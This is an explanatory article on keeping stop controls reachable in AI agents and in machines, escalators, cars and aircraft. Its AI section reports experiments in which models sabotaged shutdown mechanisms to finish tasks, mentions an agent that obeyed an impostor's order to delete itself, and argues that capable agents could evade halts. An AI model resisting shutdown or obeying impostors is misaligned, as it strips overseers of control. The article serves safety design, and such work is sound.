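# Keeping stop and abort actions reachable in AI agents and control systems

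## What it means for a stop to be reachable

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by sending mail, editing files or running programs. Anyone who runs one needs a way to stop it, as the operators of escalators, trains and chemical plants do. Including a stop control is not enough, because the person or program that needs it may be unable to reach it.

Suppose a company's agent handles mass mailings. The tools that start, schedule and halt a mailing sit on a server, and the agent's software requests the list of available tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside programs. The server has sixty tools and sends the list in pages of fifty. According to the protocol's *Pagination* guide for the Ruby language, each request returns one page, and the software has to keep asking until the server stops supplying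 a marker for the next. The company's programmers had it ask only once, so the model's list omits the halt tool, which is number fifty-seven. If the model starts a mailing that turns out to carry the wrong prices, nothing on its list can halt it. The model could finish its reply and stop, but the mailing would continue on the server. No error appears, because requesting a single page is valid.

A *stop* is any action that halts a running system. An *abort* is a stop that abandons the current task but leaves the system running; the halt tool in the example is one, because the agent stays available for other work. A *shutdown* halts the whole system. The *overseer* is the person or program entitled to stop it. A stop can also work for someone who isn't entitled to use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes an agent that shut itself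 down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to the owner's and told it to.

A *safe state* is a condition in which a halted system does no further harm, and a system can halt without reaching one. A refinery holds material under heat and pressure, so an operator who simply cuts the power may cause the release he wanted to prevent. Perez also imagines an agent that diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants, which stay down for days after someone halts the agent. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can halt "in a safe state" but does not specify what counts as one.

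A stop is *reachable* when the overseer can find it, use it and have it take effect in time, from every state of the system. If an agent sells off an investor's portfolio faster than she can read the confirmations, her stop is not reachable because she cannot use it in time. A stop that works in a fresh session but not after six hours of continuous work is also not reachable, because it does not work from every state.

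### Six steps between wanting a halt and having one

Each of these steps has to work, and each has its own everyday way of failing.

1. Offered. The system has to put the stop among the controls it gives the overseer. In another of Perez's scenarios an agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account, facing an oven with no button.
2. Noticed. The overseer has to pick the stop out. Washington's transit authority at first left the stop buttons on its escalators unpublicised for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider died when clothing caught in the steps.
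3. Expressible. The interface has to accept the command in a form the overseer can supply. A man rings his bank to block a stolen card, and the automated line will take only the sixteen digits printed on the card.
4. Delivered. The command has to travel to whatever can act on it. A train passenger pulls the alarm, and a broken wire keeps the signal from the driver.
5. Carried out. The receiving part has to do what the command requires. An office printer receives "cancel" and goes on printing the forty pages it already holds in memory.
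6. Lasting. The halt has to hold until someone entitled to restart the system does so. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner switches it off in the hallway, and the next morning its schedule sets it going again.

The mailing agent failed at the first step. AI agents are also prone to fail at the last step because, as Perez points out, a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent, and a clean stop has to close all of them.

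None of the six covers the overseer's decision to stop. Airline rules require pilots to abort an unstable approach to the runway by climbing away and trying again, but they do so in only about 3% of cases, according to figures Perez takes from the Flight Safety Foundation. That is a serious problem, but it calls for training and better warnings, which don't help an overseer whose stop is missing from the screen.

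### Why the steps multiply

If the six steps fail independently of one another, the probability that the stop works is the product of the six separate probabilities. With each step at 99%:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94

If each of the six steps fails once in a hundred attempts, the stop fails about once in seventeen. If each step works 95% of the time, the stop works only 74% of the time. For the stop to work 99% of the time, each step has to work about 99.8% of the time. The stop also can't be more reliable than its weakest step, so if five steps are perfect and one works half the time, the stop works half the time. A team that tests its shutdown routine a thousand times but never checks whether the button appears on the overseer's screen has measured only one of the six steps.

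Assuming that the steps fail independently is convenient but often wrong. Dropping the assumption changes the average success rate less than one might expect. If each of the six steps fails in 1% of attempts, the stop works in at least 94% of them (when no two steps ever fail together) and at most 99% (when all six always fail together). Independence gives a figure close to the lower bound. Dropping the assumption has more effect on when the failures happen. Suppose all six steps work in ordinary sessions, and all six fail in the one session in a hundred that has run very long and is overloaded. A tester who samples sessions at random will report that the stop works 99% of the time, even though it never works in overloaded sessions, which may well be when somebody wants to use it.

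A backup stop helps much less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Two stops that are each reachable 94% of the time would both be unreachable only about once in three hundred attempts if their failures were unrelated. If both depend on the same network connection, neither can be reached when that connection drops.

Sometimes the cause of an emergency also disables the stop. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the safety controllers, which were meant to bring the plant to a safe state. It was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Perez argues that a sufficiently capable AI agent could both create the danger and work around the mechanism meant to halt it.

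### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, shows the model its tools and carries out its requests.

A *tool* is an action the agent can request. The model gets only the tool's name, usually a sentence or two on what it does, and a list of its parameters, not the code behind it. The parameters come as a *schema*, a formal description of which fields and values a message or tool call may contain. A halt tool that requires no parameters is easier to use in a hurry than one that requires a job number.

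The harness then runs a loop. It sends the model the user's message and the tool descriptions, and the model replies with either an ordinary answer or a structured request containing a tool's name and the values to fill in. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, or when a refusal or a length limit ends the reply. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) also checks, after collecting each result, whether the accumulated text has passed a size limit.

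That check exists because of the *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the window holds up to a million tokens (words or fragments of words) in the company's newer models and 200,000 in the rest. The standing instructions, messages, tool results, tool descriptions and the model's own reply all share this space, so running out of it can damage several of the six steps at once. For example, a harness short of space may cut the halt tool from the tool list and also lose the overseer's instruction about when to use it while condensing the conversation.

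This kind of condensing is called *compaction*, in which the harness replaces earlier text in the window with a summary to make room. *CTXAgent* (2026) compares several coding agents and reports that Claude Code clears older tool outputs first and summarises when the window is nearly full, while OpenAI's Codex compacts at a configured limit of at most 90% of the window and keeps the most recent user messages up to a set budget. If an overseer typed "halt before you delete anything" at the start of a long session, that instruction is one of the oldest messages and may not be kept. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives a reason to expect this problem to grow over time. The software writes a summary before the next question is known, and each later compaction works from the previous one's output, so it can only discard more.

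*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measured how compaction affects compliance with side constraints, the conditions a user attaches to a task. In a test with tools available, the model gpt-oss-120b complied 73.4% of the time with the full conversation and 31.8% with only the compacted version. When the experimenters added the constraint again after the summary, compliance rose to 99.7%. Another model graded the replies, and the scores exclude those it could not classify. These figures cover side constraints in general, and the rate for an order to halt could differ. But an order to halt that exists only in the conversation goes through the same summary.

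It is therefore important to distinguish the overseer's stop from the agent's abort. The agent can abort only if the halt tool is in the model's context window and the model selects it. Anthropic explains that the model selects a tool based on the user's request and the tool's description, so a vague description can keep it from selecting the halt tool. The overseer's stop can bypass the model. Perez observes that the harness is conventional software, so conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account, or cutting a connection halt it whatever the model produces.

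When an overseer types "stop" into the chat, the harness may simply pass the word to the model as more text. The stop then goes through the agent and works only if the model complies, which the overseer may not realise. Perez summarises experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some of the models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Perez grants that the set-ups were stylised and show that such behaviour is possible rather than common. The results are still a good reason not to let the overseer's only stop depend on the model's cooperation.

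A stop outside the model still has to come between a request and its execution. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool request, but some tools don't let the company deploying the agent step in at that point. For instance, Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, and the model may make several before the deploying company's software receives anything back, so a check in that company's own loop can't run between them.

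The agent's abort is still useful because the model may be the first to process the evidence that something is wrong, especially when nobody is monitoring the system, such as at night. But it cannot replace the overseer's stop, and a successful test of one is not evidence that the other works.

### Silent failures and visible errors

A *silent failure* is the loss of a function without an error or warning. A single setting can determine whether a failure is silent or visible. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a page in its API reference, describes a "truncation" option that controls what happens when a request is too long for the context window. The option is disabled by default, and the request fails with an error. When the option is set to "auto", the API drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. The agent then carries on without its earliest messages, which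 is where people tend to put their conditions.

Truncation may also happen sooner than the operator expects. *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that "auto" trimmed anything above roughly 75,000 tokens, far below the models' limits. This is one user's unconfirmed account, but an operator relying on the documented limit would have little reason to check for earlier truncation.

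An older Anthropic page, *Understanding the context window*, explains that from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, a request that would overrun the window returns an error "rather than silently truncating the context". Today every Claude model returns an error when the input alone is too long, although Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can still drop the oldest text first.

A sensible rule can cause an agent to lose its stop tool silently. The Model Context Protocol requires software that connects over the web to leave out any tool whose description contains an invalid instruction for copying a parameter into the header of a web request. The protocol recommends logging a warning but doesn't require it. Leaving out the malformed tool keeps it from blocking all the others, which is the right choice for most tools. But if the malformed tool is the halt tool, the agent starts work with its other tools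 and no halt tool.

People choose "auto" because visible errors interrupt work that might have gone well. For most functions, a silent failure is tolerable because daily use exposes it. If the tool that sends mail disappears, someone will complain the same day. But a stop is rarely used in a typical month, so its absence can go unnoticed until someone needs it.

Process plants commonly handle this with a *fail-safe default*, a rule that the system halts when a signal, an answer or power is missing. A harness could likewise refuse to start a session when the halt tool is missing from the list it is about to send the model. The mailing agent would then have sent no wrong prices, and a programmer would have spent the morning finding the problem with page two.

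## Emergency stops on machines, escalators and process plants

Machine builders were working on reachable stops long before AI agents existed. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers emergency stops on machinery in ISO 13850, whose current text is *Safety of machinery* (2015). The standard isn't legally binding by itself, but laws such as the EU's Machinery Regulation require emergency stops on most machines. ISO 13850 is only eleven pages long, and most of its requirements guard against specific ways a stop can fail.

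### What ISO 13850 requires

ISO requires that a person be able to trigger the stop with "a single human action". A press operator whose sleeve has caught may have one free hand and a second or two to use it, so he can't rely on a stop that needs a key and then a button, or a button and then a confirmation. ISO also requires that nobody should have to think through the consequences before pressing. If a sudden halt might drop a load on a colleague, a careful worker will hesitate, so the designer has to remove that danger beforehand.

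An emergency stop must be available and operational at all times, including during cleaning and repair, when people have their hands inside the machine. *ISO13850*, a guide from the stop-switch manufacturer IDEC, tells users to confirm that they can reach the buttons during set-up and maintenance as well as in automatic operation.

The emergency stop must override every other function in every operating mode, except protective functions such as releasing trapped people or putting out fires, which it must leave intact. Without that priority, the machine might finish its cycle first, or a "continue" signal from its program might cancel the stop a moment later. Some equipment may also have to stay on. For example, a magnetic chuck grips a workpiece while the machine spins it, and the workpiece could fly off if the emergency stop cut the magnet's current.

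Once someone has pressed the button, the machine must stay halted until a person deliberately resets it. No start command may work before then, and the reset itself must not start the machine. This protects a worker whose arm is still inside when a colleague presses "start" at another panel. The first edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), requires that a button cannot lock in the pressed position without sending the stop command, since it would then look pressed while the machine kept running. It also requires that if several buttons have been pressed, the machine stays halted until someone has reset every one.

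The current edition also requires users to inspect the machine before they release the button. IDEC points out that the standard requires the reset to be intentional but doesn't require anything to prevent the wrong person from doing it. If three people are inside a robot cell, one can walk out and release the button while the other two are still inside. IDEC, which sells such switches, suggests using one that each worker can lock with his own padlock.

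Other rules help people find the button. It has to be red, on a yellow background where practicable, and if it is hand-operated it should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. The 1996 edition allowed that a label might sometimes be useful, but the 2015 edition advises against any text or symbol. IDEC explains that a worker who can't read the label may hesitate. To prevent accidental presses, designers should first try moving the button away from busy areas. They should add a protective collar only if other measures are impracticable, because it can also slow someone who needs to press the button.

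By default, each emergency stop button must stop the whole machine. Designers may divide a long production line into sections with separate stops if halting everything would create new hazards or needlessly affect production. They must then make clear at each button which section it stops, or someone may press the nearest one and reach into a part that is still moving.

The standard also sets a minimum reliability, which IDEC gives as performance level c or safety integrity level 1, grades on two scales for safety controls. For machinery, safety integrity level 1 means less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about eleven years) of continuous operation. Even a stop that meets all these requirements may not be used in place of guards and other safeguards, because it works only after a person has noticed the danger, and by then someone may already be injured.

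ISO 13850 excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, as well as hand-held and hand-operated machines. For example, a heavy flywheel may take just as long to run down after an emergency stop as after an ordinary one. An emergency stop button would not make it safer, and people might rely on the button. Hand-held and hand-operated machines are probably excluded because someone using a drill can release the trigger faster than they could find a separate button.

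### Buttons that look live when they are not

Industrial robots often come with a teaching pendant, a hand-held panel that workers use to program the robot's movements. The pendant has its own red emergency stop button. In some factories, workers unplug one pendant and carry it from robot to robot, while other factories use wireless pendants. A worker can therefore pick up a pendant, press a stop button that looks normal, and have no effect on the robot in front of them.

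A note in ISO's 1996 standard advised taking care to avoid confusing active and inactive emergency stops. The 2015 edition made this a requirement. The clause that IDEC quotes requires at least one emergency stop to be always available on the machine, for example in a fixed position. The builder must also take at least one further measure against confusion. The button can light up only when it is active, a cover can hide it when it is inactive, or the factory can provide proper storage for disconnected pendants.

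These options are not equally good. If the lamp in an illuminated button burns out, the worker assumes the stop is inactive and loses a moment turning to the fixed one. If someone forgets to put away an inactive pendant, a worker may press its stop button repeatedly before realizing it doesn't work. I expect storage to fail most often, because it depends on everyone on every shift remembering to do it.

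The 1996 edition takes a better approach to stops that workers trigger by pulling a rope along a conveyor, requiring the machine to stop automatically if the rope breaks or comes loose. Workers then notice the fault immediately, although the machine halts unnecessarily. A wireless pendant can work the same way if it sends a continuous signal and the machine halts when the signal disappears.

### Three ways to stop a machine

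Another standard, IEC 60204-1 on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop by what happens to the power that drives the moving parts.

| Category | How the machine stops | Drive power afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controls cut drive power immediately | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The controls slow the machine under power, then cut it | Off | Yes |
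| 2 | The controls bring the machine to a halt under power | On | No |

Category 0 is the simplest and depends on the fewest working parts. But a heavy saw blade may coast for a minute after the power is cut, while a motor that still has power can brake it in a few seconds. Category 1 uses this braking, so it depends on the braking controls working. The builder must choose between them based on a risk assessment.

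Category 2 suits ordinary pauses, such as a robot arm holding a part in position until the next step. It doesn't qualify as an emergency stop because the motors still have power, so a single faulty signal could move the arm while someone is reaching past it.

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

Both permitted emergency-stop categories end with the drive power off, but in a chemical plant, switching everything off may be an operator's worst option.

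In a hypothetical reactor, two liquids react and release heat. At 80°C the reaction releases 100 kilowatts, and pumps circulate cooling water that can remove up to 150 kilowatts. An operator sees a leak and cuts the electricity. The pumps stop, but the reaction continues because the liquids are already in the vessel. As a rule of thumb, reaction rates double with every ten degrees, so the reaction releases 200 kilowatts at 90°C and 400 at 100°C. If the operator restores the power at 100°C, full cooling will remove only about 200 kilowatts, even though a hotter vessel gives off heat faster. The temperature will keep rising until the liquids run out or the vessel ruptures.

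A safe shutdown of this reactor follows a set order. The feed valve closes first so that no fresh material enters. The cooling goes to full flow, and the stirrer keeps turning because hot spots can form in unstirred liquid. If the temperature still rises, an injected chemical inhibitor stops the reaction. The operators cut the power only after the mixture has cooled.

Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown and describes the layers of protection around it. Operators respond to alarms first. If they fail to bring the process back under control and a measurement crosses a threshold, a *safety instrumented system* of sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment back up this system.

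Whether an automatic shutdown comes in time depends on the temperature that triggers it. At 84°C the hypothetical reactor releases about 132 kilowatts of heat and full cooling removes 160, so a shutdown at that temperature works. At 90°C the reactor releases 200 kilowatts and full cooling removes 175, so cooling alone can no longer bring the temperature down, although closing the feed valve still helps.

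The fail-safe default of many safety instrumented systems is compatible with the warning against cutting the power, because engineers have decided beforehand what each part does without electricity. In the reactor, one spring would close the feed valve, another would open the cooling valve, and water would flow from a tank above the vessel. A reactor without those springs and that tank has no safe response to a power cut. Perez notes that this fail-safe design is the industry's dominant practice, though IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems, doesn't require it. Plants also have to test these systems at intervals, because nobody can tell during normal running that a shutdown valve has rusted open.

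Because a plant has to be shut down in the right order, the law restricts who may stop one more tightly than who may press a machine's emergency stop. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other workers who see a danger have only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Its refinery rules now guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. This keeps untrained people away from a hazardous procedure, but a worker who smells gas still has to persuade a qualified operator to shut the unit down.

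### The escalator at Davis station

Anyone present may stop an escalator, and they need no training to do it. That did not save Steven McCluskey, who fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston, on 27 February 2026. Atlanta Black Star's *'He Was Somebody'* (2026) reports that he fell at 4:58 a.m. and that his clothing caught in the escalator and tightened around his throat.

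More than a dozen people passed McCluskey in the next 22 minutes, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which draws on NBC Boston and the *Boston Globe*. None of them pressed the stop button. An employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. The sources disagree about whether anyone had called for help by then. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by called the emergency number after about 18 minutes, which brought the staff, while Infobae reports that nobody had contacted the emergency services when the employee arrived.

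Two people pulled at McCluskey and then moved on. They were willing to help, so the indifference that many viewers of the video blamed doesn't explain their behavior, though it may explain those who walked by. The two tried something harder and less useful than pressing the stop button, perhaps because they never noticed it or didn't know that passengers were allowed to use it. The video doesn't show which, but the remedy depends on why people didn't press the button. A better sign helps someone who is looking for a way to stop the steps, but does little for someone who has decided not to get involved.

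In an earlier accident at Boston's Back Bay station, an escalator full of people suddenly ran backwards, and nine of them went to hospital, CBS News reported. The passenger who stopped it told NECN, "I knew that they had a stop button", and described searching until she found it. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) now advises riders to locate the buttons at the top and bottom as they approach.

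Until a rider died, Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalators' emergency buttons, because pranks could injure riders as well as cause a nuisance. For ordinary halts the escalators used a "glide stop", which brought the steps to rest gently within 60 inches (about a metre and a half). The emergency button stopped them at once, so a prankster could have thrown people down the stairs. London handles the same risk by fining anyone who stops an escalator without an emergency, which leaves the button visible to people who need it. However, a fine works only if someone can identify the culprit, and Perez points out that this is often impossible when everyone present could have pressed the button.

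### What the second accident can and cannot prove

After McCluskey's death, the MBTA began a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. According to a summary on the news aggregator Particle News, announcements on the stations' digital signs showed where the buttons were. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* quotes the authority's message that anyone can press the red "STOP" button and should then call the emergency number.

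On 31 July 2026, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH (2026) reported that the person just ahead of her pressed the stop button and that the woman had a hand injury. According to Perez, the escalator was stopped after about two minutes, compared with more than twenty in February.

Two accidents can't show that the campaign worked. If it had no effect and riders press the button in half of all such accidents, there is still a 25% chance that they would miss it in the first accident and press it in the second (0.5 × 0.5). If they press it in 80% of accidents, the chance is still 16% (0.2 × 0.8).

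The circumstances also differed. McCluskey fell before five in the morning, and some of the people who passed him were on the parallel staircase. The woman in July had someone directly in front of her. By then, the video of McCluskey had circulated widely, so riders may have learned about the button from the news rather than the MBTA's signs. Passengers also sometimes used these buttons without any campaign, as at Back Bay. Such cases are probably underreported, since reporters rarely cover an escalator that someone stops before anyone is badly hurt.

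The MBTA could learn more by recording every entrapment at all its stations and how long it took someone to stop the steps, then comparing the months before and after the campaign. It could also ask those who pressed the button how they knew about it. The missing evidence is not a reason to delay the campaign, which is cheap and addresses a plausible cause.

### Knowing about the stop is not enough

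Unlike the riders at Davis, airline pilots know the controls, have practised the go-around, and have rules for when to make one. They are required to go around if an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high as it nears the runway. Yet even though the go-around is available to them, crews make it in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 project by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis that Perez cites.

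A likely reason is that most of those landings end well, so crews learn that continuing works. A go-around also burns fuel, delays the flight and is demanding for the pilots close to the ground. ISO 13850 is meant to let machine operators stop a machine without weighing such consequences, but an aircraft designer can't do the same for a pilot. The aviation industry has responded by adding automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

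Some machines stop automatically. When a woman had a seizure on an escalator at Harvard station and her clothes caught in the machinery, the automatic shut-off stopped the steps as soon as they jammed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Woman Falls Down Subway Escalator*. But such a sensor responds only to the condition its designers chose, and at Davis in February the steps kept moving until the employee arrived.

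## A car ignition button and an aircraft trim switch

People can know where a stop control is and try it immediately, but still fail because it requires a movement they have never needed before. This happened to drivers of several Toyota and Lexus cars when their accelerators jammed.

### The Lexus near San Diego

On 28 August 2009, Mark Saylor, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer, was driving his wife, daughter and brother-in-law in a Lexus ES 350 that a dealer had lent him while his own car was being serviced. One of the passengers called 911 to say that the accelerator was stuck. The car reached the end of the freeway at more than 100 miles per hour, hit another vehicle and flew over an embankment into a dry riverbed. All four people in the Lexus died.

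The San Diego County Sheriff's Department report, which Sergeant Hill sent to federal investigators (Hill, 2009), attributes the crash to a rubber floor mat made for a Lexus SUV. The mat was too large for the sedan, nobody had clipped it down, and the accelerator pedal caught on it. When Hill put the same type of mat in another ES 350, the pedal stuck every time he pressed it. However, Toyota's technicians could not recover any data from the damaged recorder, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report inconclusive on floor mat’s role in fatal Toyota crash*, investigators could not rule out other mechanical or electronic faults.

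In a car with a key, the driver can turn the key to shut off a racing engine. The ES 350 had a button instead. A short press stopped the engine immediately when the car was stationary, but the driver had to hold the button for three seconds when it was moving. The ES 350 Saylor was driving would have covered 528 feet (about 160 metres) in that time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota’s runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats*. Nothing on the dashboard indicated the delay. The sheriff's investigators thought it unlikely that Saylor knew about it, although the manual for his own car, a Lexus IS 250 with the same kind of button, described it.

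Nobody knows whether Saylor pressed the button. Hill learned that a man who had borrowed the same car earlier that week did press it. The car kept accelerating to 80 or 85 miles per hour after he lifted his foot. He braked hard and pushed the button a few times, but the engine kept running. When the brakes had slowed the car to 25 or 30, he got it into neutral and stopped. He too owned an IS 250, and he had never heard of the three-second hold. When he returned the car, he told the receptionist he thought the mat had caused the problem.

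The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, already knew about the button. Its test centre had examined the car in 2007, and NHTSA's *2007 Lexus ES-350 Unintended Acceleration* describes three ways to stop it with the accelerator jammed. All of them worked in the tests, but each had a drawback:

- The brakes required more than 150 pounds of force on the pedal instead of the usual 30, because an engine at full throttle can't replenish the vacuum that assists them. The car took more than 1,000 feet to stop instead of less than 200.
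- Neutral was hard to find, because its "N" on the shift diagram was closest to the gate for a sport mode.
- The button took three seconds. Few owners knew this, and the manual didn't mention the three seconds.

NHTSA closed that investigation after two months, in October 2007, and advised drivers to learn how the button works, according to its *ODI Resume* (2007). Two years later, at least two customers of the dealership that lent Saylor his car owned push-button Lexuses and still didn't know how the button worked. A month after the crash, Toyota told owners to push the button firmly for at least three seconds and added, "Do NOT tap". That advice helps only drivers who have read it and can remember it in a high-speed emergency.

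A faster button might not have saved Saylor. The investigators concluded that his brakes had most likely failed from prolonged use at high speed and that he ran out of time and options. But the button was the only control that could have cut engine power without the driver having to find a gear, and it worked only for people who already knew its special rule.

### Why designers want a delay and drivers tap

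A button within easy reach is also easy to hit by mistake. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011), a proposed rule on keyless ignition, describes a driver who reaches for another control and accidentally shuts off the engine. The car then loses its power steering and, after a few presses of the brake pedal, its power braking, perhaps in fast traffic. Requiring a three-second hold prevents almost all accidental shutoffs, since few people press a button that long without noticing.

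NASA engineers, who helped NHTSA investigate Toyota's cars, explained why requiring drivers to hold the ignition button for three seconds fails in an emergency. Someone who parks twice a day turns off the engine with a short press more than 700 times a year. In an emergency, people fall back on what they have practised most, so when the first tap does nothing, they tap again. Repeated taps never stop the engine, because the three seconds must be unbroken.

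In July 2007, a runaway Toyota Camry hit another car in California and killed its driver. The Camry's driver told investigators he had pushed the power button several times and hadn't known he needed to hold it. Owners described similar episodes in complaints to NHTSA. The agency acknowledged that most of these complaints were unverified, so they show how drivers behave when the button doesn't work as they expect, but not how often this happens.

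Requiring a longer hold prevents more accidental stops but also blocks more deliberate ones. The best length depends on how often each of these errors occurs and how much harm it does, and NHTSA asked the public for data comparing the two risks. Duration is also a poor way to tell deliberate presses from accidental ones, because a panicking driver's tap can be as short as an accidental bump. Repetition is a better sign of intent, because a frightened driver often presses the button three times in a row, while an elbow seldom does. Like ISO 13850, NHTSA also suggested placing the button where people are less likely to hit it by mistake, such as with a wrist or bracelet.

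Some drivers never press the button. Yon (2007), in *Consumer Interview and Vehicle Inspection*, interviewed a 70-year-old woman whose ES 350 accelerated out of control on an expressway near Chicago. She steered around slower traffic for about three miles before hitting a pick-up truck at roughly 60 miles per hour, and escaped with bruises. She hadn't tried the button because she was afraid of what it would do while the car was moving. Toyota later told owners that drivers can still steer and brake after switching off, though with more effort. A shorter hold wouldn't have helped her, because she needed to know beforehand that the stop was safe to use.

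### The half-second proposal

In January 2011, the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a professional body that writes voluntary standards, issued J2948, a recommended practice on keyless ignition. That December, NHTSA published a proposal that built on parts of J2948. The distances below assume a car travelling at 120 miles per hour, the speed that the 528-foot estimate implies.

| Rule | Hold needed while moving | Distance covered during the hold | Do repeated taps work? |
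|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 Lexus ES 350 | 3 seconds | 528 feet | No |
| SAE J2948 | Between 0.5 and 2 seconds | 88 to 352 feet | Yes, two or three in a row |
| NHTSA's proposal | 0.5 seconds | 88 feet | No |

NHTSA proposed the same half-second hold whether the car was moving or parked, and the engine would have had to stop within one second of the initial push. The agency rejected SAE's range because the delay would still have varied from car to car. Manufacturers would mostly have needed only new software.

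The proposal relied on habit. If drivers always held the button for half a second when parking, the same movement would work in an emergency. But a tap as short as 0.06 seconds could still start the car, because NHTSA thought drivers wouldn't tolerate a longer press. Drivers would have practised two different movements on one button. NHTSA left out SAE's repeated-press rule because it expected the half-second hold to make repeated tapping unlikely. NHTSA may have been right, but accepting repeated presses as well would have protected drivers who tapped anyway.

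NHTSA considered requiring a separate red kill switch in plain view, like the engine stop control it requires on motorcycles. It didn't propose one because of the cost and because it couldn't tell whether drivers would find it easier to use. It also decided not to let the car shift itself into neutral instead of stopping the engine. Some manufacturers preferred this option because it keeps the power steering and brakes working, but NHTSA feared that an engine still racing after the driver tried to switch it off would cause confusion.

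Ten years later, NHTSA had still not finalized the proposal. In its 2021 infrastructure law, Congress ordered the agency to require that keyless cars turn themselves off after idling for a set time. That protects people from carbon monoxide in garages, but it doesn't change how the button works in a moving car. NHTSA had also proposed in 2012 that pressing the brake should override a jammed accelerator, but it withdrew that proposal in 2019 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems*. A brake override has an advantage over any button because drivers already know to brake in an emergency.

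### Two switches on the Boeing 737

The pilots of a Boeing 737 raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing a control column. Holding that force is tiring, so they adjust the *trim*, the tilt of the horizontal surface at the tail, until the nose stays where they want it without constant effort. Thumb switches on the columns run an electric motor that tilts this surface. The pilots can also tilt it by hand with large wheels beside their knees.

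Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on the earlier 737, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS was meant to compensate by trimming the nose down. The original design relied on a single sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated a high nose, MCAS trimmed the nose down in level flight, and it could do so again five seconds after the pilots finished correcting it.

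The earlier 737 and the 737 MAX both have two cutout switches for stopping a trim motor that runs when it shouldn't. On the earlier 737, one switch cut off automatic trim and the other cut off the pilots' thumb switches. This allowed a *selective stop*, which halts a faulty function and leaves the others working. On the MAX, either switch cut off both, so a crew could stop MCAS only by giving up their own electric trim, which left them with only the hand wheels.

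According to a May 2019 *Seattle Times* report, Boeing said the new wiring matched its procedure, which had always told pilots to use both switches. Boeing had kept two switches so that the cockpit would resemble the earlier one. A reasonable argument for this procedure is that a crew with a runaway trim motor may not know which circuit is at fault, and flipping both switches saves them from having to find out. A crew on the earlier 737 would also have lost the use of their thumb switches if they had followed the checklist, so the rewiring removed an option that the hardware had offered but the instructions had never included.

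### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, a 737 MAX left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. That April, Ethiopia's accident investigators published a preliminary report with a timeline from the flight recorders. The timeline gives the trim in units, where a lower number means more nose-down.

Shortly after take-off, the left sensor began giving a false reading, and the captain's stall warning went off. About a minute later, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the trim from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds. The captain briefly used his thumb switch to bring it back to 2.4. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS moved the trim to 0.4. The pilots trimmed back up to 2.3. The first officer then called for the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. MCAS's next command did not move the tail.

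The crew had found the right switches within about 40 seconds, and the switches had worked as Boeing designed them to. But the tail was now fixed about two units below where it had been before MCAS first moved it, and both pilots had to pull hard on their columns to keep the nose up. The captain asked the first officer to try the hand wheel, and the first officer reported that it wasn't working.

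Part of the reason was speed, as the engines were still close to take-off power. The force of the air on a surface grows roughly with the square of speed, so it about doubles between 250 and 350 knots. Pulling on the columns also put a load on the tail that made the wheel harder to turn. The pilots could have relieved this load by letting the nose drop for a moment, but they were close to the ground and already struggling to climb.

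About two and a half minutes after the cutout, the flight recorder registered two short nose-up inputs from a thumb switch, and the tail moved slightly. This was possible only if the crew had turned the electric trim back on. Turning it on restored the motor they needed but also reconnected MCAS. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. The aircraft dived and hit the ground within half a minute, killing everyone on board.

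Cutting the power to the hypothetical reactor in the previous section stopped its pumps but not the reaction. Similarly, the cutout stopped MCAS but left in place the trim MCAS had already applied. It also disabled the crew's thumb switches, which were the easiest way to undo that trim. With the earlier wiring, a crew could have switched off automatic trim and still used those switches to bring the nose up.

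### What the investigators disagree about

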